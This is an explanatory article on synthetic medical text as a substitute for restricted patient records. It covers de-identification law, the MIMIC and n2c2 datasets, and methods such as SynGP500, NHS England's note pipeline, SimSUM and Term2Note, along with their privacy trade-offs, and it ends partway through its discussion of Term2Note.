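# Synthetic Medical Text as a Substitute for Patient Records: Privacy, Uses and Limits

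## What is synthetic medical text, and why are patient records restricted?

Synthetic medical text is clinical writing about patients who do not exist. It takes the same form as real records, such as consultation notes or discharge summaries (the accounts hospitals write when patients go home). A person or a program can write it, and today it is often written by a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to produce more. Researchers and developers mostly use synthetic notes because they cannot get real ones.

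A team building software to summarise hospital notes for the next doctor who sees the patient needs example notes to train the software and other notes to test it. A large hospital has plenty of suitable notes, but it cannot simply hand them over because each is a confidential account of a patient's illness. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a survey, describes the same dependence on scarce, restricted material in work on paramedics' reports, emergency calls and patients' messages to their clinics.

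### What the notes hold

Some fields in a health record, such as diagnosis codes, drugs and laboratory results, take their values from fixed lists. The free text holds much of what those lists leave out. For example, a clinician can use a code to record asthma and add in the note that the inhaler ran out a week ago and that the patient never thought it worked. Some diagnoses never reach a billing code, according to *TIDE 2.0* (2026), which describes software for removing identifiers from notes. *Generation of Synthetic Clinical Text* (Alshaikhdeeb, Hemedan and colleagues, 2025) reports that mental health records rely especially heavily on narrative. Although hospitals have spent decades adding structured forms, clinicians still use free text to tell each other what is going on and to set out plans for care, according to *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023).

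Clinical prose is also unusual. *Clinical document corpora* (Hahn, 2025), a survey of German collections, describes broken grammar, spelling mistakes and in-house abbreviations, all typical of people typing under time pressure for colleagues who will understand them. One German classification distinguishes more than 400 types of clinical document. Writing habits also differ between hospitals. Hahn describes a model that was trained to assign diagnosis codes in one hospital's eye department and then tested in two others. It mostly got common disorders right, but its accuracy on others, particularly rare diseases, varied considerably. Textbooks and journal articles are therefore poor substitutes for clinical notes, and notes from a different hospital may be imperfect ones.

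### Why hospitals cannot simply share them

A database manager can remove patients' names from a table by deleting the "name" column, but in a medical note the identifying details are spread through the sentences. A note might mention the patient's name, his daughter's name and the village where she found him on the floor.

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs patient records. HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* describes the two ways a hospital can meet the law's de-identification standard. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 listed kinds of identifier and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. Under Expert Determination, a specialist assesses the risk of re-identification and documents the reasoning.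 Both methods leave some risk even when applied properly, according to a summary of the guidance on the legal news site JD Supra.

Much of that risk comes from combinations of facts. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) gives an example from children's cancer care, where a named specialist centre, a rare diagnosis and a date of service can together identify one child even after the standard identifiers have been removed. A single phrase can also be enough, such as "the accident was widely reported in the press", cited by Alshaikhdeeb and colleagues, because a reader could look up the report. Xiang and Cai (2021), in *Privacy Protection and Secondary Use of Health Data*, note that HIPAA's list covers identity information but not other sensitive attributes, which may combine into a quasi-identifier, a set of facts that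 can together identify someone. They also describe a five-level scheme for access to hospital data, in which a researcher needs a higher level of trust to read de-identified notes than to use de-identified tables.

European law has no equivalent of the American list. On Hahn's reading, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires patients' explicit consent before anyone outside the hospital uses their data, and German law permits publication only where breaking privacy would take "unreasonable efforts", which it does not define. The hospital's ethics board must also agree, and administrators usually block release because they fear legal action. Hahn found 32 distinct collections of real German clinical text. Outsiders can access at most five, and only two are ready for release under a standard agreement. One of those two, Bronco, contains 200 discharge summaries, but its makers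 shuffled their 11,000 sentences to protect the patients, so it has no intact documents.

Johnson and colleagues blame much of the difficulty in sharing free-text patient records on the cost and complexity of de-identifying them. Public hostility does not seem to be the main obstacle. A citizens' jury in the UK favoured sharing free text for research, on strict conditions that included proper de-identification.

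### De-identification in outline

De-identification means finding the identifiers in a text and then removing or replacing them. Older software finds them using dictionaries of names and rules for patterns such as telephone numbers, while newer software uses neural networks trained on notes in which people marked the identifiers by hand. The software may then replace each identifier with a blank, a label such as "[hospital]", or a realistic substitute, such as "Mr Patel" for "Mr Jones". Realistic substitutes keep the text readable and give some protection to any real name the software missed, since a reader cannot easily tell which names are false. *TIDE 2.0* cites evidence that these substitutes do not harm word-labelling models trained on the altered text. Deleting everything the software flags, however, removes clinical content along with the identifiers.

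Finding the identifying details is the weak step, because software that works well on one hospital's notes can fail on another's. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a neural model that was trained on one well-known set of notes and found only 39% of the names in a different set, written by nurses. Dictionary tools found 97% of them. Developers therefore tend to err towards deleting too much, since a missed name breaches privacy while a needless deletion only removes some content. Even then, language models can still be used to re-identify people from notes that strong systems have cleaned.

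### The real notes that researchers can get

Two American collections have supplied a large share of the real notes that language researchers use. MIMIC comes from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Johnson and colleagues report that its current set of notes contains 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients and 2,321,355 radiology reports. To remove identifiers, the team ran a rule-based system alongside a neural network and replaced everything that either one flagged with three underscores. Earlier work had measured the method's sensitivity on radiology reports at 99.9%, and a manual check of discharge summaries found no remaining identifiers. That sensitivity is about as high as any published, but it still means missing roughly one identifier in a thousand across millions of documents, which helps explain why the notes are not openly available for download.

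The hospital's ethics committee (in the US, an institutional review board or IRB) approved the sharing and waived the requirement for patients' consent. According to MIMIC's website, a researcher who wants the notes must complete a course in human-subjects research, obtain credentials from PhysioNet (the platform that distributes the data) and sign an agreement. PhysioNet's *Credentialed Health Data Use Agreement 1.5.0* limits use to scientific research. Signatories promise not to share access or try to identify anyone, and to report any identifying detail they come across.

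In June 2026, PhysioNet warned that staffing changes were likely to delay access applications significantly. It has also added restrictions. PhysioNet's *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program* (2025) barred users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries from certain datasets to comply with a US Justice Department rule. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) applies the ban on sharing to text that researchers send to outside companies' models, and strongly recommends models that run on a researcher's own machines. Researchers who use a cloud service must verify that the provider does not keep the text, train on it or let employees read it.

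Under the guidelines attached to Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues' *MIMIC-IV* (2021), the parent database, researchers should also treat any dataset or model derived from MIMIC as sensitive and share it only through PhysioNet under the same agreement. As worded, this rule includes fictional notes from a model trained on MIMIC.

The other collection is i2b2, now called n2c2. It grew out of annual competitions in clinical language processing that began in 2006, according to Harvard's DBMI Data Portal, which hosts it. Its sets are much smaller than MIMIC. For example, n2c2's *Data Sets* lists 889 discharge summaries for 2006 and 1,304 records from 296 patients for 2014. The organisers withhold part of the 2010 data and all 1,000 psychiatric intake notes from 2016 because of ethics-board limits. The two collections overlap, since 505 summaries in the 2018 competition came from an earlier release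 of MIMIC.

Partners HealthCare's *Data Use and Confidentiality Agreement*, which governs i2b2 data from that Boston hospital group, requires applicants to describe a specific purpose, which Partners approves or refuses at its sole discretion. Applicants may test a tool on the notes, but they may not build the notes into a product, and they need written consent to pass them to a subcontractor.

A team that gains access still has a narrow sample. MIMIC's current notes cover two document types from one hospital, and the n2c2 sets consist mainly of discharge summaries from a few American hospital systems. Both are in English, and neither offers a collection from general practice, where most people usually see a doctor. Companies sell access to wider material. The data vendor HealthVerity, for example, advertises a de-identified product built from more than 2.5 billion notes. Such products are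 of some help to a drug company but probably less useful to a university group working on Norwegian text.

### What counts as synthetic

A synthetic note has the form of a clinical note but describes a fictional patient or encounter. Such notes originate in different ways. Clinicians write some of them from their own knowledge. The German corpus JSynCC, which Hahn classes as synthetic, takes 870 operative reports and case descriptions from textbooks for medical students. A language model writes others from scratch, with no patient record in its prompt. Examples are SynGP500, a set of invented general-practice notes, and the synthetic notes from NHS England. A third group is derived from real records. GraSCCo, another German corpus, has 63 documents based on real discharge summaries and clinical documents found on the web. Its editors changed the wording, sentence structure and medical facts,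 and added false details, until re-identification seemed "virtually impossible" to Hahn. This group also includes notes produced by a model that has learned from thousands of real ones.

Bedrick, Doğruöz and Nisioi (2025), in *A Typology of Synthetic Datasets for Dialogue Processing in Clinical Contexts*, argue that "synthetic" and "real" are two ends of a continuum. They grade datasets by what the makers did to the individual texts. Type 1 text is as people originally wrote or spoke it. Type 2 is existing text altered to a clear specification, for instance by paraphrasing it or removing names, so that each result still has a traceable source. Type 3 text is new. Every dataset gets two grades, one for what humans did and one for what machines did. They developed the scheme from a review of doctor–patient conversations but consider it applicable to notes as well. Under this scheme, a de-identified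 real note is already a little synthetic, and it becomes more so if the software swapped in false names.

Type 3 includes datasets made in very different ways, as two of their examples show. For part of ACI-bench, a doctor talked to a volunteer who acted out symptoms from a prompt. For DoPaCo, researchers had brief, restricted access to de-identified transcripts of real consultations, trained a model on them, and used the model to generate a large number of new conversations. Both datasets consist of new text, but DoPaCo is a statistical imitation of what real patients told their doctors, while that part of ACI-bench used no real consultations. Because the definition of type 3 allows generation that draws on real data, the grade alone doesn't show whether a dataset puts patients' privacy at risk. One also has to know whether patient records were used at any stage, whether in training, prompting,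 rewording or scoring.

### Privacy, realism and utility

Bedrick and colleagues start from a definition that the US Census Bureau uses for synthetic data in general. Given a real dataset D, one produces a new dataset D′ such that

- no individual entry in D′ also appears in D,
- the relevant statistical properties of D′ match those of D, and
- nobody can recover the original entries from D′.

The definition suits tables better than prose. It is fairly clear what it means for two tables to have the same average age, but much less clear which properties of a thousand discharge summaries should match, or how to prove that no original can be recovered. Notes generated from scratch have no D, so the first and last conditions don't apply, and the middle one requires an outside set of real notes for comparison.

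Still, the definition helps separate questions that people often confuse. Its first and last conditions concern privacy, or whether anyone can learn something about a real person from the text. The middle one concerns realism, or how closely the text resembles what clinicians write. The definition does not cover utility, or how well the notes serve a stated task such as training a model to find drug names. Yet studies most often measure utility, according to the systematic review by Alshaikhdeeb and colleagues.

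A good result on one question is weak evidence of a good result on the others, and sometimes evidence against it. The review warns that making generated text more similar to real text can reproduce the unusual details that identify a patient. It also found that rather incoherent notes could still be useful, because they were used to train a model, not to teach people. Conversely, a note that mixes up hypertension and hypotension may look quite normal but be a bad example for software that sorts patients by condition.

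### From written cases to language models

Medical schools have long had actors play patients for trainees, and the recordings and notes from these sessions are an early form of synthetic clinical material. Computer generation began with rule-based programs. The best known is Synthea, an open-source simulator from the American non-profit MITRE. It simulates imaginary patients' lives in steps, using rules and probabilities drawn from public health statistics and clinical guidelines to determine whether a patient falls ill, sees a doctor or receives a drug. Its output is essentially a structured record, with codes, dates and test values. This is useful for testing a hospital database and can supply the facts for a fictional note, but a person or another program has to write the prose. Programs that filled in templates could do this, though crudely. SynthNotes, from 2018, was designed to produce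 mental health notes in bulk.

Neural networks then became the main way to generate the text. At first, they learned from real notes to predict the next character or word. Alshaikhdeeb and colleagues searched for work published from 2015 to August 2024 and kept 94 of 1,398 articles. Most of the activity was from 2018 onwards, and the GPT family of language models was the most common technique. The 94 articles include systems that draft reports for clinicians and methods that only swap synonyms in existing text, so fewer than 94 studies tried to replace patient records.

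Researchers have since shifted towards prompting, which means giving a model written instructions. *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 59 peer-reviewed biomedical studies from January 2020 to April 2025, most of them about text. Of these, 44 relied mainly on prompting, 50 produced English data, and about half made their data accessible. The review lists privacy protection as the purpose of only four studies, which is a little surprising for a field that so often cites confidentiality as its reason to exist. In 40 studies the synthetic data was used alone for training, and in the other 15 it supplemented real data.

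## How can clinical notes be generated without any patient records?

A language model can write a plausible GP consultation note on request. Getting 500 varied notes is harder because, without further guidance, the model tends to write much the same note repeatedly, a fault that *SynGP500* (Songsiritat, 2025) calls distributional collapse.

Real notes vary because patients and doctors do. Someone who generates notes from scratch has to supply that variety, usually by deciding who each patient is and what is wrong with them before the model writes anything. The facts can come from a curriculum, treatment guidelines, published statistics or a clinician's own experience. "From scratch" means only that the designers gave the model no patient records. As Songsiritat points out, outsiders don't know what GPT-5 was trained on, and it may be recombining clinical text from its training data.

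### SynGP500: from a curriculum to a consultation

Australian general practice has almost no public clinical text. Its clinics have many separate owners, and the country has no national research repository for their notes. American hospital notes are a poor substitute. Even the drug names differ, with Australian GPs writing "Panadol" where American doctors write "Tylenol". Songsiritat, a GP, released SynGP500 in December 2025 to fill some of the gap. GPT-5 wrote its 500 notes about adult patients. Anyone may use them for non-commercial purposes, and Songsiritat says this doesn't require ethics approval.

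The conditions come from the 2022 curriculum of the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners, which sets out what a GP must be able to manage. It covers everyday problems such as high blood pressure and colds. It also covers problems that a GP will seldom see but must not miss, such as Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands fail, or giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. Notes from a single real clinic might include one such case or none, too few to train software on. Songsiritat left very rare diseases, such as Takayasu's arteritis, for a later version that would draw on specialist curricula.

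A curriculum doesn't show how often each problem turns up, so Songsiritat weighted the choice of cases by published results from BEACH, a national study of what Australian GPs do. This was meant to make coughs far more common than adrenal failure. According to the University of Sydney's *Bettering the Evaluation and Care of Health*, about 1,000 GPs took part each year from 1998 to 2016, and each recorded 100 consecutive consultations with consenting patients. The published percentages come from real consultations, but the generator never received a record of any of them.

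SynGP500 is a compromise between the curriculum and the BEACH survey. A set of notes that followed BEACH strictly would include hardly any of the uncommon conditions, while one that gave every curriculum topic equal space would look nothing like a GP's week.

Songsiritat then varied the setting and remoteness of the cases. The nine settings include ordinary clinics, telehealth, home visits, residential aged care and Aboriginal health services. Each setting limits what the GP can do. For example, a GP on the telephone can't feel a patient's abdomen. Remoteness is graded on the Modified Monash scale, which runs from MM1 (big cities) to MM7 (very remote areas). In MM1, a patient with a major heart attack can go straight to a hospital that will open the blocked artery with a stent, but in MM6 or MM7, the GP has to give a clot-dissolving drug and arrange for a team to collect the patient.

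Social circumstances are also meant to change the care. In one of Songsiritat's examples, a GP considers injected antibiotics instead of tablets because the patient has no stable housing. In another, a patient's casual job makes it hard to get to physiotherapy. These notes are meant to give software trained on them examples of social circumstances affecting a decision. Adding a line to each note with the patient's occupation and housing would have been easier, but would not have provided those examples.

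The last ingredient is a writing style, which Songsiritat supplied through a library of "personas", or instructions for writing like a particular imaginary GP. One GP might write in clipped fragments and another in full paragraphs. They also differ in which abbreviations they use, how much of their reasoning they spell out and how often they mistype. Some follow the SOAP layout that many doctors learn (subjective, objective, assessment, plan), and others write a narrative.

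One generated note is about a 57-year-old casual tiler with a swollen knee, who says his "bloody knee keeps blowing up". He owns knee pads but leaves them in his truck. His diabetes review is overdue, he ran out of tablets a few weeks ago, and he has missed several appointments. He also wants forms filled in for a benefits and housing application. The GP does the blood tests on the spot because the patient may not come back for them. In another note, a shop worker with a sprained ankle asks for an MRI scan and strong painkillers. The GP doesn't order the scan and records that the patient is unhappy about this.

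After generation, a language model screened the notes for serious errors, such as biological impossibilities or a drug prescribed for the wrong condition. Songsiritat reviewed the flagged passages and corrected real errors, but left differences in style of practice unchanged. This saves time when one doctor has to check about a quarter of a million words, but errors the model does not flag never reach the doctor. Songsiritat acknowledges that some notes may still contain clinical inaccuracies.

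The notes are probably a little longer than what a hurried GP would write, because Songsiritat wanted every one to contain something useful. Their average length is unclear because the paper's figures conflict. It gives an average of 606 words, but its total of 245,271 words for 500 notes implies an average of about 491.

### Checking the spread without real notes

The published checks don't compare the synthetic notes with real GP notes, which would be the obvious test, because Songsiritat had no ethics approval to use real ones.

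One check compares the notes with BEACH. A language model sorted them into BEACH's categories of reasons for visiting a GP, and Songsiritat reviewed a tenth of its decisions. These are some of the results:

| Reason for visit | BEACH (%) | SynGP500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription | 8.8 | 7.2 |
| Test results | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Cough | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Depression | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Other skin symptom | 1.1 | 3.4 |
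| Swelling | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Other | 40.4 | 28.1 |

Most categories are within one or two percentage points of BEACH. That is close for prescriptions but not for the small categories. Depression is twice as common as in BEACH, and miscellaneous skin symptoms are three times as common. These differences involve few notes, since one percentage point of 500 notes is five notes. Songsiritat attributes the biggest gap, in "other", to a deliberate emphasis on conditions in the curriculum.

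Agreement with BEACH is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Songsiritat had used BEACH to choose the cases. A good match shows that the weighting worked, but not that the notes resemble general practice in ways BEACH did not measure.

The categories are another limitation. They match those in *General practice activity in Australia 2015–16* (Britt, Miller and colleagues, 2016), where they describe the reasons patients gave for their visit, before the GP had made any diagnosis. A patient with Addison's disease who complained of tiredness would count under "weakness/tiredness", so SynGP500 could match BEACH in every category and still have an odd mix of diseases.

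The populations differ too. Britt and colleagues included patients of all ages, and children under 15 accounted for about 11% of consultations, whereas SynGP500 has no children. Patients in the survey could give up to three reasons for a visit and gave about one and a half on average. Songsiritat's comparison omits three of the survey's thirty most common reasons (diabetes, shoulder complaints and foot complaints), so neither column of the full table adds up to 100%. The survey ended in 2016, so its figures were nearly ten years old when SynGP500 came out.

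Songsiritat also measured the variety of the vocabulary using the moving-average type–token ratio, which is the average share of distinct words in a window that slides along the text. SynGP500 scored 0.909 with a 50-word window, so about 45 of every 50 words were different. That rules out very repetitive prose, but the measure covers only short stretches of text, so 500 copies of one note would score about the same as a single copy. Clipped notes also tend to score higher because they leave out words like "the" and "of" that ordinary sentences repeat.

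Comparing whole notes is a better way to detect copies. A program called an embedding model turned each note into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. Songsiritat then calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of notes. For two lists *a* and *b*, this is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

and a value of 1 means that the two lists point in exactly the same direction. The average was 0.52, with a range from 0.09 to 0.95. Clearly the model did not write the same note 500 times, although at least one pair is very close. It is less clear how good 0.52 is. Notes on heart failure and impetigo will differ whatever the quality of the writing, and there is no figure for real Australian GP notes to compare it with.

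The paper also reports that 0.83% of the words contain typing errors and presents this as a sign of realism. Since the personas called for errors, the figure mainly shows that GPT-5 followed its instructions. Songsiritat tested whether training on the notes helped software pick out medical concepts, but the test notes were also fictional. A comparison with real GP notes was awaiting ethics approval when the paper appeared.

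### NHS England: one patient, many notes

Each SynGP500 note stands alone, but notes from a hospital stay have to make sense together, because many people write about the same patient over several days. NHS England needed sets of such notes to develop a tool that drafts discharge summaries. NHS England's *Synthetic Clinical Notes* explains that data governance processes had delayed the use of real notes, and that the licences on open collections often allow only scientific research. The team built a pipeline (a series of programs, each working on the output of the one before) that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the notes. In June 2026, the team released 20 to 50 notes for each of 70 fictional patients.

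NHS England illustrates its pipeline with Karl Timothy Birch, a fictional patient who comes into hospital with chest pain and shortness of breath. Code from an earlier project on artificial GP records generates his name, gender and date of birth. The pipeline then selects a reason for admission from a list of common ones for people of his age and gender, and generates some of the staff who look after him.

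Next, the pipeline puts these details into a prompt for GPT-4o to generate Karl's journey through the hospital, a timeline of events that would be realistic for a patient admitted with his symptoms. At this stage, the timeline contains only short summaries of the events. A second prompt, which the team calls a judge, is used to have a model check whether the journey is realistic for that kind of admission.

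The pipeline then produces the clinical notes, with a separate request to the model for each event. Each request includes a template based on ones real clinicians use and the writing style of the staff member. One style calls for examination findings in five short bullet points labelled A to E, after the ABCDE routine for assessing sick patients (airway, breathing, circulation, disability, exposure). Each staff member keeps the same style throughout the patient's stay, so a reader could in principle recognise a particular doctor's notes. In the example in NHS England's *Can AI Write Clinical Notes?*, the seventh note about a breathless patient is from a ward round.

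#### Why the notes have to agree

Suppose one of Karl's notes recorded an allergy to penicillin and a later one recorded no allergies. If the discharge tool left the allergy out of its summary, nobody could say whether it had made a mistake, because the notes contradict each other. Other errors, such as a scan result dated before the scan, would spoil a test in the same way.

Real records contain contradictions, and a good summarising tool has to cope with them. NHS England lists contradicting diagnoses among the kinds of noise that synthetic notes can introduce "in a controlled way". Control matters because a developer knows how the tool should handle a planted contradiction, while an accidental one makes the test unreliable.

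The journey keeps Karl's notes consistent with one another. After GPT-4o writes a note, another prompt instructs a model to compare it with Karl's details and the journey up to that point, and to correct it if necessary. The main requirement is that the note accurately includes everything in the event. Extra detail is acceptable if it fits, since a full note necessarily contains more than a one-line summary. The pipeline can repeat the check to review the first round of corrections.

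The check compares each note with the journey but not with the other notes, so it can miss contradictions between notes. If the journey doesn't mention Karl's home life, he could live with his wife in one note and alone in another, and both notes would pass. The team's list of possible faults includes patients whose condition is inconsistent between notes.

Some checks don't need a language model. The team's evaluation software, for example, compares timestamps to test whether each patient's events are in date order. *Patient-Zero* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses such checks much more extensively. Its system produced 60,000 fictional patient records covering 98 diseases, also without using real records. It builds each record in stages: an outline of the disease, then the patient's background, then the symptoms, then the test results. At every stage, fixed rules check such things as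 the order of events, the arithmetic, whether a measurement is physically possible and whether a disease is compatible with the patient's anatomy. A language model checks only the relationships that are hard to write down as rules. If a section fails, the system regenerates it, up to a set number of attempts.

That division of labour seems sensible. A rule that rejects impossible blood pressures will do so every time, whereas a model may accept one, particularly if the same model wrote the note. But rules only catch errors that someone anticipated.

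#### Typing errors and levels of checking

Karl's notes are still too tidy, so the pipeline finishes by adding abbreviations, typing errors and staff sign-offs. The team first added abbreviations with a simple find-and-replace program and a list compiled by a clinician. Some abbreviations depended too much on context, so a language model now adds them instead. Ordinary software adds the typing errors by swapping neighbouring letters, hitting the wrong key, dropping characters or doubling spaces. Each member of staff has their own error rate, so some consistently make more errors than others. Because these changes come after the notes are checked against the journey, an abbreviation that altered the meaning could go undetected.

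Clinicians read the notes in several rounds during development, and their complaints, such as that the notes were too wordy, led to changes in the prompts. The dataset comes at several levels of validation (Bronze, Silver and Gold) so that users can trade realism against scale. Lightly checked notes may be enough to test whether a program crashes on 50 notes at once, but judging whether a summary is accurate requires much more confidence in the notes it is based on.

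The pipeline has settings for the reasons for admission, the rate of typing errors and the inclusion of rare or novel diseases. It can also produce a second version of a note with the patient's gender changed, which lets a developer see whether a tool summarises the same illness differently for men and women. This would be difficult with real records, because no two real patients differ only in gender.

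None of this uses patient data, but NHS England has a further plan that would. Once the discharge tool is in use, the team could turn real cases that the tool handled badly into synthetic ones and share them between hospitals as tests. Because those notes would be generated from real records, the privacy argument for the 70 invented patients would not apply to them.

### SimSUM: fix the facts, then write the text

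In SynGP500 and the NHS England notes, a language model invents many of the clinical facts as it writes. The model has much less freedom in SimSUM, a set of 10,000 fictional GP visits that Rabaey, Heytens and Demeester (2025) created to study how software can extract symptoms from notes. They renamed it from SynSUM to avoid confusion with synthetic data made from real data.

Every visit starts as a row in a table, with values for 16 variables. They include underlying conditions such as asthma and smoking, two diagnoses (pneumonia and the common cold), five symptoms, whether the GP prescribes antibiotics, and how many days the patient stays at home. The values come from a Bayesian network, which is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each effect given its causes. A doctor with more than 30 years in primary care drew the arrows and supplied most of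 the probabilities, basing them on personal experience and figures for the local practice and for Belgium.

No doctor could fill in a separate probability for every combination of causes, so the team used a shortcut for most of the symptoms, called a noisy-OR. It assumes that each cause has its own independent chance of producing the symptom:

P(symptom) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

Here p₀ is the chance that something outside the model produces the symptom, and each of the other terms corresponds to a cause the patient has. For breathlessness, p₀ is 0.05, and smoking and pneumonia each have a value of 0.3. A smoker with pneumonia and no other listed cause therefore has a roughly 53% chance of being breathless (1 − 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.7). Asthma has a value of 0.9, so a patient with only asthma has a chance of about 90%.

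The computer draws values for causes before their effects until the row is complete. GPT-4o then receives the symptoms and underlying conditions in a prompt and writes a note with a history and a physical examination. The prompt leaves out the diagnosis, which a GP would not yet know while taking notes. The diagnosis still affects the text indirectly, because the prompt describes each symptom in words that suit its cause. For instance, a cough from asthma might come in attacks, while one from pneumonia might persist. GPT-4o also writes a shorter version of each note with many abbreviations.

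#### Labels that come with the text

Software that extracts symptoms needs examples with the correct symptoms marked. With real notes, someone has to read and mark each one, which is slow and requires permission to see the notes. In SimSUM, each patient's symptoms were recorded in a table row before the note was generated, so a researcher can use a cough recorded there as a label without anyone reading the note. The other datasets offer something similar on a smaller scale. Each SynGP500 file name includes a standard code for the patient's condition, and Karl's journey records what a summary of his stay should cover.

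These labels are correct only if the text matches them. Rabaey and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare each of the 10,000 notes with its prompt. It flagged 52 as inconsistent, which the team regenerated and checked by hand. Five GPs also reviewed a random sample of 30 notes, deducting a point for each discrepancy. Their average consistency score was 4.69 out of 5, or about one discrepancy for every three notes, whereas GPT-4o had flagged about one note in 200. The GPs applied a stricter standard, since they also penalised breaches of the prompt's other instructions, and most of the discrepancies they found were extra symptoms that GPT-4o had made up. Even so, GPT-4o's low count should not be taken as the error rate.

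Some mismatches between the row and the note are deliberate. Patients forget to mention things and doctors don't write everything down, so the expert also estimated how often a note would mention each symptom. When the patient has the symptom, breathlessness appears in the prompt 95% of the time, but pain only 75% of the time. In the other cases, the prompt instructs GPT-4o to leave the symptom out. The row may then record pain that the note doesn't mention, and no program could determine from the text alone that the patient is in pain.

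Rabaey and colleagues trained simple programs to predict each symptom from the notes and scored them by F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The score was 0.96 for breathlessness and 0.81 for pain. The lower score for pain is only partly a sign that the program read the notes poorly, because the label describes the patient rather than what the GP wrote.

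SimSUM also marks the phrases that mention each symptom, for researchers who need to know what the note says. GPT-4o found these phrases after the notes were written, so they are less certain than the values in the table. In a manual check of 100 notes in their longer form, about 94% of the marked phrases were correct, and GPT-4o had found about 99% of the phrases it should have marked. In the compact notes, it found only about 94%. The team could send all 10,000 notes to an outside company's model only because the patients were fictional.

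## How are synthetic notes made from real records, and how can that be kept private?

A hospital with thousands of discharge summaries can have a program imitate them, instead of using a curriculum or a table of probabilities to decide what its synthetic notes should contain. Its own notes already have the local abbreviations and the usual mix of illnesses. The danger is that the program will reproduce facts about real patients. Researchers have tried several methods, which differ in how much of each real note they use and who receives it.

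### Extracting keywords

One precaution is to give the language model a list of phrases from the note instead of the note itself. Chuang, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Privacy Amidst Innovation with Large Language Models*, tried this with 9,817 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, an older release of the Boston hospital's records. Two programs picked out key phrases based on features such as how often and where each phrase appeared. The phrases went into a template, similar to a fill-in-the-gaps exercise, which a language model completed to produce a new note. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ran on a HIPAA-compliant cloud service, so the phrases left the team's computers. A third model, Mistral 7B, ran locally.

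The hospital had removed names from MIMIC's notes, so to test for leaks the team filled the blanks with invented names, places, dates and numbers, then searched the models' output for them. For comparison, it also gave the models whole notes, and "normalised" notes without digits or symbols.

When Mistral received whole notes, 87% of the notes it produced repeated a date and 85% repeated a location. When it received keywords instead, the figures fell to 0.02% and 30%. The repeated locations were among the keywords, and the team points out that a filter could remove them beforehand.

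The study also counted notes that contained more than one kind of identifier. When the models were given whole notes, it found 270 from GPT-3.5, 490 from GPT-4 and 567 from Mistral. It reports none for keywords. These counts must leave out some combinations. If 87% of Mistral's notes contained a date and 85% a location, at least 72% contained both, yet 567 notes are under 6% of the total. The counts probably cover only combinations that included a name, since all the reported ones did.

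To measure utility, the team trained software on the synthetic notes to assign each patient's main diagnosis, then tested it on real notes. Software trained on real notes scored about 0.75 out of 1. (The paper gives 0.746 and 0.754 for two versions of the real notes, but switches which score belongs to which version between paragraphs.) Training on notes made from keywords gave about 0.71, and training on notes GPT-3.5 made from normalised text gave 0.749. Using keywords therefore lowered the score by about four points, on a test that was fairly easy because the software only had to choose among a handful of common diagnoses, and a patient's keywords may well have included the answer.

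Researchers can also ask patients for consent, at least on a small scale. In *Privacy-, linguistic-, and information-preserving synthesis of clinical documentation through generative agents* (2025), Van Velzen, van der Willigen and colleagues modelled the structure and language of synthetic records on the records of 13 physiotherapy patients with back pain. All 13 had consented, and the team removed identifying details from their records by hand.

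### Rewording real notes

Rewording a real note keeps most of its content but changes how it is expressed, whereas reducing it to keywords discards most of the prose. Liu and Nguyen (2024), in *Rephrasing Electronic Health Records for Pretraining Clinical Language Models*, cut MIMIC-III discharge summaries into chunks of about 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), because earlier work had found that models tend to lose information when they reword longer passages. Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2 and Gemma 2 then paraphrased the chunks. All four models are small enough for a hospital to run on its own machines, so the notes need not go to an outside company. One version of the instructions asked for English like Wikipedia's, another for professional medical English, and another for medical English with explanations of the terms.

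Each combination of model and instruction produced 20 million tokens of reworded text. Liu and Nguyen trained a very small language model on each set and measured its perplexity on later MIMIC notes. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. In nearly every case, the reworded notes gave lower perplexity than Asclepius, a set of notes ChatGPT wrote from patient profiles in the medical literature. Adding reworded notes to real ones cut perplexity from 10.76 to between 8.75 and 9.49, although the combined sets also contained more text. In a test of whether one clinical statement follows from another, models trained on real and reworded notes were right about 84.5% of the time, compared with 82.8% for models trained on real notes and Asclepius.

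Liu and Nguyen did not test privacy or determine how often the rewording changed the clinical meaning, and they kept no record of which output came from which chunk. A reworded note has the same patient, illness and sequence of events as the original, so someone who knows the story could still recognise it. Ma and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*, argue that simple rephrasing does little to stop membership inference (attempts to tell whether a particular person's record was used) because it leaves the meaning largely intact. Their experiments used research abstracts and Reddit posts.

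### Training a generator

A generator can instead learn from many notes at once, so its output need not be a version of any single note. Wu, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies*, trained language models with about a billion parameters on 122,000 discharge notes from MIMIC-IV. Software split each note into up to six sections and extracted the medical terms from each, such as "diarrhea" and "Vancomycin". The models learned to write each section from its terms and the sections before it.

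To make a synthetic note with Term2Note, the team took the terms from a real note held out of the training set. The model wrote several candidates, and the team kept the one with the lowest perplexity according to a separate medical language model. Term2Note therefore uses real data both in training and in generating each note.

Even a list of terms can be distinctive. In a large sample of MIMIC-IV notes, more than half contained at least one clinical term that appeared in no other note. In some sections, such as medication, over 96% of notes had a unique combination of terms. Term2Note therefore has an optional step that adds random noise to the terms before the generator receives them.

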